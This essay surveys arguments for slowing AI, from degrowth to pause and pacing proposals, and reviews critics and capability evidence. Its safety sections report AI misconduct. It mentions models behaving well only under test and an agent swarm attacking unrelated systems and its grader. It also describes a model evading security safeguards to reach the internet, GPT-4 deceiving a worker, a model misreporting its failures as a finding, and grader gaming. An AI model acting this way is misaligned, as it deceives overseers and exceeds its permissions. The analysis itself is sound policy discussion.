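An economist who favours growth would say that degrowth targets output when it should target carbon dioxide, which harms the climate. On this view, governments should tax emissions and otherwise let people produce as much as they like. The tax would be high for a data centre that burns gas and low for one that runs on nuclear power. Britain has more than halved its emissions since 1990 while its economy grew by about four-fifths. The fall is smaller if one includes emissions from making the goods that Britons import.

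Growth also pays for things that degrowth advocates want, such as health care and pensions, without taking the money from somebody else. A general reduction in computing would limit a hospital's research as well as an advertising company's. Under a cap with tradable permits, the advertiser might well outbid the hospital for them.

Degrowth scholars accept that emissions can fall while an economy grows, but doubt that they can fall fast enough. In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied eleven rich countries that had cut emissions while growing, and calculated that at the rates achieved, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 percent. Parrique argues in *A response to the Financial Times* that environmental pressure is harder to reduce in a growing economy than in one that isn't growing.

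This is hard to deny, but the two sides disagree about how much people would lose by making the task easier in this way. If a carbon tax can do the job with less harm to living standards, it is a better tool than slower growth. Vogel and Hickel's calculation extends past trends, which a stiff tax would change. Voters have resisted stiff carbon taxes nearly everywhere, but it is difficult to imagine the same voters choosing a planned reduction in consumption. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson reject degrowth partly for this reason in *Abundance* (2025), a book that urges the American left to build more housing and clean energy. Resilience's *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (2026) objects that they never engage with degrowth's ideas.

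AI could make the dispute much more pressing. Simple models predict that AI would raise growth rates tenfold, to around 30 percent a year. Output would then double about every 2.6 years, and pollution per unit of output would have to halve just as often to keep total pollution from rising. O'Neill and colleagues expect the scale of activity to outweigh any gain in efficiency. A growth economist could answer that an AI able to do all human work could also design and build clean power stations at that speed. Nobody has seen an economy like this, so we can learn little about it from the evidence from Britain or the eleven rich countries.

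A cap on electricity might not slow AI progress for long. The leading AI chips have become roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and better algorithms get more out of each chip, so companies could keep training stronger models with the same power. People who want AI to use fewer resources could accept that, but it wouldn't satisfy those who fear what the stronger models might do.

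## AI safety advocates who want slower development

AI safety advocates who want slower development expect a company to build AI that nobody can control, and they want time to learn how to control it first. Unlike the Luddites and the degrowth scholars, they would be just as worried about a superintelligence that used little energy and took nobody's job.

### The argument for buying time

These advocates argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to align and oversee it. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data, reward the behaviour they like, and then test it to find out what it has learned, rather than programming its goals directly. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only during the test. If this continues, the advocates argue, somebody will eventually train a system that can resist correction before anyone knows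 how to make it accept correction.

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safer by studying its failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and designers built stronger aircraft. This method requires people to survive the failure and be able to investigate it. Safety advocates think it would fail with a superintelligence, which could copy itself to other computers, deceive investigators and prevent them from switching it off. They conclude that developers must get alignment right before they build such a system, and that slowing development to allow time for this is worthwhile.

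The benefit of a delay depends on how much it lowers the risk. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is more than most enthusiasts expect. A year's delay would still save more of the people alive today than it would lose if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The median researcher in the survey that Noah Smith cited put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 to 10 percent, so the delay would have to remove roughly a tenth of that risk. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. But the delay would have no benefit if nobody made progress on safety during that year, or if less careful developers took the lead.

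Hans Jonas would have refused to do this sum, but most safety advocates do weigh the probabilities.

### Slower AI and faster medicine

The argument for slower development is specific to AI. Someone can accept it without disliking technology in general, just as someone can want trials for a new drug without disliking medicine. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, says on its website that "most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists". Many of them were excited about AI before they came to fear it.

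Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants AI to improve more slowly, though he sees great benefits in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with his prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He feels the urgency in Marc Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths.

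In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks governments to treat the most advanced AI models like aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. But he wants some other technologies, including medicine, to move faster. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, and he fears that AI will produce more good candidates than the agencies can handle. He asks regulators to work out now when they would accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests.

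A follower of Andreessen could reply that the two halves of Amodei's position conflict, because if AI finds the cures, slowing AI would delay them even if the regulator worked faster. The follower would be right about the delay, and Amodei has to accept it and weigh it against the deaths that AI might cause.

### From slowing down to a ban

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. People who feared superintelligence had spent more than a decade trying to design a safe version, and she asked why so few of them had considered not building it. She discussed many ways of slowing progress, from regulation to researchers declining to work on the riskiest projects. She didn't propose a particular halt or specify how long one should last or under what condition it should end.

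Grace also argued that restraint is common, because societies already hold back many technologies that some people want. One of her examples is that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A strep from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that governments can hold a technology back, and that they sometimes hold back one they shouldn't.

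The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training anything stronger than GPT-4. If the companies wouldn't stop quickly, its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would ensure systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They said they didn't want a pause on AI development in general.

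The letter left open what should happen if the six months ended before the rules were ready. No leading laboratory paused, so the question never came up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign. A week after the letter appeared, he wrote in *Time* that it asked for too little and that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his full case against building superintelligence with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it, so it ends up with drives that only loosely match what its trainers rewarded. They compare this to human evolution. It favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would want energy and materials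 to pursue those goals, and people would die because they were in the way or because they might build a rival superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all work on more capable AI. They want inspectors to monitor advanced chips, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would ban publishing research into more efficient methods, and they accept that governments might have to bomb a data centre operating in violation of the treaty. They set no date for the halt to end. They mainly hope that scientists could use the time to make some people more intelligent, and that these people might then solve alignment.

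The weakest step in the argument is from "loosely matches" to "everyone dies". Current models do sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, which supports the first half of the argument. But they do what people ask most of the time, and it isn't obvious that an AI with only moderate concern for humans would kill them all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would find arrangements it preferred to any that included living people. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain will find the proposed limit of eight chips reasonable, but it looks extreme to someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, since it would place many university laboratories under international inspection.

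In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would not apply to other AI, and the preamble acknowledges that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

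Between 2023 and 2025, the campaigners went from asking for a pause of fixed length to asking for one that would last until certain conditions were met. Conditions keep a pause from ending before anybody has solved the problem, but they can turn it into a permanent ban if a sizeable minority of scientists never agrees. The statement also doesn't define where superintelligence begins, so a company could train a long series of slightly better models and deny each time that it had crossed the line.

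### d/acc, between the camps

Vitalik Buterin's proposal, d/acc, focuses on which technologies to speed up. He set it out in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which looked forward to a future "vastly brighter than the present thanks to radically transformative technology". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants inventors to put more effort into technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that hackers can't easily break into.

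Vitalik Buterin shares the accelerationists' distrust of central control. If each town or household could protect itself, people would have less need of a powerful government or company to keep them safe. But he agrees with safety advocates that AI differs from earlier inventions because it might replace humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. In January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*, he proposed an emergency brake. Large AI chips would run only with weekly authorisation from several international bodies, so that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He preferred to try legal liability first.

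That makes d/acc compatible with a pause, although an accelerationist could support nearly everything else in it. Its main difficulty, which Ray Kurzweil raised against Bill Joy, is that the same technology can serve defenders and attackers. An AI model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first. Strong defences would help a great deal against terrorists and criminals, and probably against today's AI agents, but much less against a superintelligence that could find ways round them. Parts of the proposal also conflict, because inspectors can watch a few large data centres far more easily than millions of independent machines.

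### Amodei's reasons for slowing down now

Amodei's support for slowing AI is surprising because his company, Anthropic, trains some of the strongest models in the world. Until the summer of 2026, he thought the best approach was to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, which would push competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices. In September, he wrote that this was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

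One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. He wrote that this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that his own company, Anthropic, was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the difference to help from AI.

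Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

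The other thing that changed Amodei's mind was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

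The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their developers didn't intend. The forecast is much more speculative, because defenders will also have better AI by then and Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at the dates. It does at least have a deadline, between March and September 2027, which many warnings about AI lack.

### Why he rejected a pause in 2023

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter asked for a pause too early. His question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now watch models misbehave and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger,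 if developers spent it on alignment.

This point about laboratory research is sensible but a little too simple. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers had it enlist a human worker, and it wrote to him that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The deception was small and the test was staged, but somebody could have studied it. Governments could also have used extra time in 2023 to train inspectors or agree on how to count chips. Amodei himself says that pacing would give society more time to debate how to use AI, which would also have been useful three years earlier.

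His argument also raises a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If the best research needs models strong enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, halting development at a low level of capability would leave scientists without those models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that learning from increasingly strong models is safe only until one can overpower humanity.

### Three steps without a halt

Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

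1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

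Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei thinks everything else depends on them, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody can check whether the company keeps it. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He expects the international step to be even harder, and he would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China while negotiating.

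Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time over each one to align it, add safeguards and let outsiders confirm the work. He says progress "will still seem fast". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

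Pacing is closer to pausing than this suggests. The November essay outlines a law under which the government could block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. A company that couldn't make its next model safe would have to pause, perhaps for years, until it could. The main difference is that the signatories of 2025 would forbid superintelligence until there was agreement that it was safe, while Amodei would let companies continue until a model failed a test. He also trusts companies and regulators to set the test, whereas the signatories want the public's consent too.

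### How others replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks and would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips, dissented. Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

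The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay was about market position. Berkowitz reports that he saw it as an argument for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Testing rules do cost small companies proportionally more, but the law Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which removes much of the advantage to larger ones.

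Critics on the left distrust the companies for other reasons. In a 2025 paper, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argued that AI laboratories and safety organisations had taken it upon themselves to decide how much risk was acceptable, and had replaced the strict limits that engineers use for systems such as nuclear plants with vaguer ones of their own. Their objection applies to Amodei's first step if the company and the evaluators it picks also set the standard.

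Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop building data centres to give democracy "a chance to catch up", as he said in December 2025. An advantage of this approach is that anyone can check whether construction has stopped. Amodei also wants time for public debate, but he thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic anxieties, which he would address directly through measures such as wage insurance.

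In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubted that an AI company could restrain it. He noted that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also found the comparison with banking weak, because bank supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't fine anybody. This seems the best objection to the plan as Amodei first published it. Amodei partly met it in November by asking for mandatory tests, which would give a government or its licensed testers the power to block a model.

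Some safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's positions on liability and on letting states pass stronger laws. But Mowshowitz complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that good choices can make the risk very small, and called the safety standard Anthropic sets for its competitors "woefully inadequate". A company that leads on capability so that others will copy its safety practices also gives them a reason to match its speed.

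### What had happened by December 2026

OpenAI was the first to act. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. At the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

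Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. Under this arrangement, METR's November reports contained redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that something was missing, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public would see.

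On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

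Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The 14-day wait is much weaker than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, a comparison Parekh takes from a Reuters report. If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, since the company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Even a 90-day wait wouldn't quite cancel out the doubling of speed that METR estimated.

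Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, Lotz reports. That would restrict capability as well as the speed of development, so in principle it goes further than a waiting period, though they didn't commit OpenAI to a number. Google DeepMind seemed to be going the other way. A day earlier, according to Constantin, it had credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

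Governments had done less. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that American legislation had largely stalled, though that could change once the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Every slowdown so far has therefore been voluntary, and the company that chose it can end it at any time.

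### How the groups compare

Each column in the table describes a typical member of the group, and "pause advocates" includes people who want an indefinite ban on superintelligence.

| | Luddites | Degrowth advocates | Philosophical pessimists | Pause advocates | Pacing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to | Machines that employers use against workers | Ever-growing production and consumption | Technology as a system that nobody steers | AI too powerful for anyone to control | Capability growing faster than safety |
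| Why | Lost pay, skill and bargaining power | Damage to the planet for little gain in wellbeing | Lost freedom, and possibly human survival | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Loss of control and misuse, which could also cost the benefits |
| Would slow | Particular machines in particular workplaces | Total use of energy and materials | Large-scale technology in general | Training of the strongest models | The rate at which the strongest models improve |
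| Would resume | Once workers have a say in how employers use the machine | Within ecological limits, without a return to constant growth | Seldom, if ever | After a set period, or once safety conditions are met | No general stop, so each model proceeds when it passes its tests |
| Other technology | Good or bad depending on who controls it | Welcome if it is useful and frugal | Mostly harmful on balance | Mostly good | Mostly good, and some of it too slow |

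Several people fit two categories. Dan McQuillan judges machines by what they do to workers and communities, like a Luddite, and wants much less computing, like a degrowth advocate. Jonas belongs with the philosophical pessimists, but his rule against gambling with humanity's existence would justify a pause on superintelligence even for someone who welcomes all other technology. Sanders combines the Luddites' concern for workers with a demand to stop construction. Musk supported a pause by signing the 2023 letter and pacing by endorsing Amodei's essay in 2026, and he has kept building AI throughout.

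## Whether AI is powerful or oversold

Safety advocates want to slow AI because they expect it to become too powerful to control. Many other critics oppose it because they think it works badly, companies sell it on false promises, and talk of superintelligence is part of the sales pitch.

### The case that AI is a con

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the AI project has always been "more fantasy than reality", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review.

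Bender and Hanna start from how people understand language. A reader decodes the words and also guesses what the writer knows and is trying to say. When she reads fluent text from a chatbot, she does the same by reflex and imagines a mind behind it, although there is none. In *Beyond the Hype*, a short summary of their book, they call this a "parlor trick". They think the reader supplies most of the intelligence she thinks she sees in the chatbot.

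The trick is useful to employers and governments. Bender and Hanna expect AI to make most people's jobs worse rather than take them. A studio could have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Officials could use chatbots as an excuse to cut spending on doctors, teachers and lawyers, while rich people keep seeing human ones. Greg Corrado, the head of health AI at Google, said he wouldn't want the company's medical model, Med-PaLM, to be part of his family's care.

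Bender and Hanna argue that "boosters" and "doomers" are alike, because both expect companies to build a machine that outthinks people and both ignore the harm that existing products do. The netwars review *The AI Con* (2025) reports their conclusion that hype doesn't have to be true to do harm. They are right, and so part of their case doesn't depend on how good the technology is. For example, a manager who believes the advertising can lay off half his staff before he finds out whether the software works.

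### One ideology or several

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres have a theory of why boosters and doomers resemble each other. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, whose followers want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology;
- extropianism and cosmism, whose followers hope that new kinds of minds will spread through space;
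- singularitarianism, the belief that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence;
- rationalism, the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that both camps grew out of this bundle. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say the eugenicists' racism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things a person can. They also say these people talk about "safety" to escape accountability. Bristow and colleagues report a related charge that elites dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everybody.

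Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky share some assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds aren't special and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. But Brennan argues that sharing assumptions doesn't put two people in one movement, because people need some common premises to have an argument. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, such as that citizens should vote for their leaders. Many people also believe one item on the TESCREAL list and reject the rest. The programmer Alice Cecile, for example, is a transhumanist who considers AI "an unfolding disaster" and the fear of extinction somewhere between worrying and delusional.

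Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI could kill everyone within 30 years. This also answers Bender and Hanna's complaint, quoted in Eye magazine, that people who claim to care about humanity's future should work on cutting carbon emissions. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. The median AI researcher's estimate for AI was at least 50 times higher.

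Brennan slightly overstates the case in saying that philosophy hardly matters, since longtermists would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk than other people would. But people don't have to be longtermists to worry about a 5 percent chance of dying. People who aren't transhumanists worry too, such as the evangelical pastors who wrote to President Trump in 2025 about uncontrollable machines.

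Another problem with the eugenics argument is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true, though they may help explain its followers' blind spots. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software.

Torres thinks technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. Brennan quotes Torres's view that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certain, and that people should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan objects that ending innovation and the control of nature would kill premature babies and people on ventilators, but allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than intended. Taken literally, the quoted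 view makes Torres a far more thorough decelerationist than Yudkowsky, who wants to stop only AI.

Many critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that critics had made their case mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work had developed it rigorously. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Those who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The experiments don't show whether legislators and charities, who have limited time and money, can act on both.

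### What the models could do by late 2026

*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, and the evidence has changed a great deal since. Fluent writing can fool a reader, but a mathematical proof's validity doesn't depend on how it is read, and a computer program can check it line by line. AI has now proved results that had defeated mathematicians for decades, including the Millennium Prize problem that took a model 88 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

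The same goes for software, which can be tested by running it. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Latent Space, an industry newsletter, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

AI now also outperforms people on some office tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. They scored about 37 percent on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant. Mercor earns its money from AI development, and it chose well-defined tasks of medium length, so the result is weak evidence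 of how well AI could do an accountant's whole job. It still shows real ability at the tasks tested.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models had met the standard on any task. The failures of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the most surprising because those models top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

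*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of testing, in which the leading models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch's style, included far too much information. An employee would be told to redo such work, but someone would first have to find the mistakes.

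These results are evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a research staff, but they don't support the view that the technology is mostly fantasy. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. By November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

Models also guess when they don't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's "hallucination rate" at 59 percent, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. The rate excludes correct answers, so a model with the same rate that got 60 out of 100 questions right would have given about 24 wrong answers and declined 16 times. Only Fable 5.2 got more facts right on the same test, but GPT-6.2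 Astra often guessed when it should have declined. That matters most to people who can't check the answer, such as a patient with an unfamiliar symptom.

The two sets of results are compatible if we separate what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. They suggest this gap is why AI has so far added so little to economic output, since a person still has to check work that is two-thirds right.

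An unreliable AI system can still be dangerous. An employer needs nearly every piece of work to be right, but an attacker can ignore failed attempts. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99 percent. A model that can't do a junior researcher's job might therefore be a serious danger to a hospital's computers. Taking over a country would require a long series of successes, so the models' mistakes protect against that for as long as they continue.

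### Which objections survive capable AI

The organiser of the AI Skeptics Reading Group wants reasons for hating AI that are "resilient to the petty advances engineers make", unlike the complaint that AI draws hands with six fingers. Whether an argument would survive such advances is a good way to sort the critics' arguments.

The "parlor trick" argument fails because it doesn't explain how a model proves a theorem, though it does explain why people in 2022 thought a chatbot understood them and why some still fall in love with one. Complaints about wrong guesses are fair today, but engineers are trying to fix that fault, so a campaign built on those complaints could lose its basis with the next release.

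Bender and Hanna's argument about public services still partly holds. It is scandalous to give poor patients a chatbot that diagnoses illness worse than a doctor does, but it might also be scandalous to withhold the chatbot if it does better or if the patients would otherwise have no doctor. Bender and Hanna would answer that care consists of thought and a relationship as well as correct words. No improvement in accuracy can refute that answer, which is close to Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists.

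Their prediction that AI won't take jobs looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2024. Their prediction that it will make jobs worse doesn't depend on AI being good, as Brian Merchant argued about cheap, passable work. Capable AI could also make jobs worse, because a worker whose employer could replace her entirely would have even less bargaining power than one who spends her days correcting a chatbot.

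Arguments about power get stronger as the models improve. A company that sells a useless product can waste its customers' money, but one that controls a system able to do most office work could have power over whole industries and governments. Dan McQuillan fears an official with the right passwords, and that official is much more alarming if the software works well.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice has also held up well. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can work out safety tests, rather than one system meant to do everything. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward. Nobody can write a test for every use of such a system. Safety advocates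 share this worry, and many would be happy with narrow medical or scientific tools. But many of the successes above came from general models, so a society that followed the advice would probably have to give up some of them.

Cecile argues that people have reason to object to AI whether or not it works. If it works, it could displace billions of workers and make surveillance far more accurate. If it is a scam, the investment bubble will burst and there will be "one hell of a crash". But whether AI works still affects what people should prepare for. Someone who expects a crash should worry about pension funds and half-built data centres, while someone who expects AI to work should worry about who owns it. Cecile expects it to work, and tells people who refuse to use it that they must still adapt to it.

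### Protesting "AI" as one thing

Luccioni and LaCroix, who want protesters to name particular systems, think the word "AI" causes much of the confusion. People use it for a technique, a product or a machine that doesn't exist yet, often in the same conversation. They don't agree on what a system must do to count as AI, and the systems they call AI may not share a common nature.

Companies can profit from the broad use of the term "AI", because executives can cite the climate benefits of one kind of system to excuse the emissions of another. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2026 that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants to fix the climate should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the most useful methods for climate research are mostly small predictive models. The language models behind the data centre boom need far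 more energy and have done little for climate research so far.

They also describe the fear of AI as a moral panic in reverse. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from a group of outsiders. In this case, the heads of AI companies raise the alarm about their own products, which signals to investors that the products are powerful and gives the companies a reason to ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

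That may well describe some executives, but not Yudkowsky, who has no model to sell, or Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google. Calling the fear a moral panic also assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which is the point in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix rely on some old evidence about what AI can do. They cite a METR study of tools from early 2025, in which programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster but took 19 percent longer. The study is still a good warning against trusting people's impressions of their own productivity.

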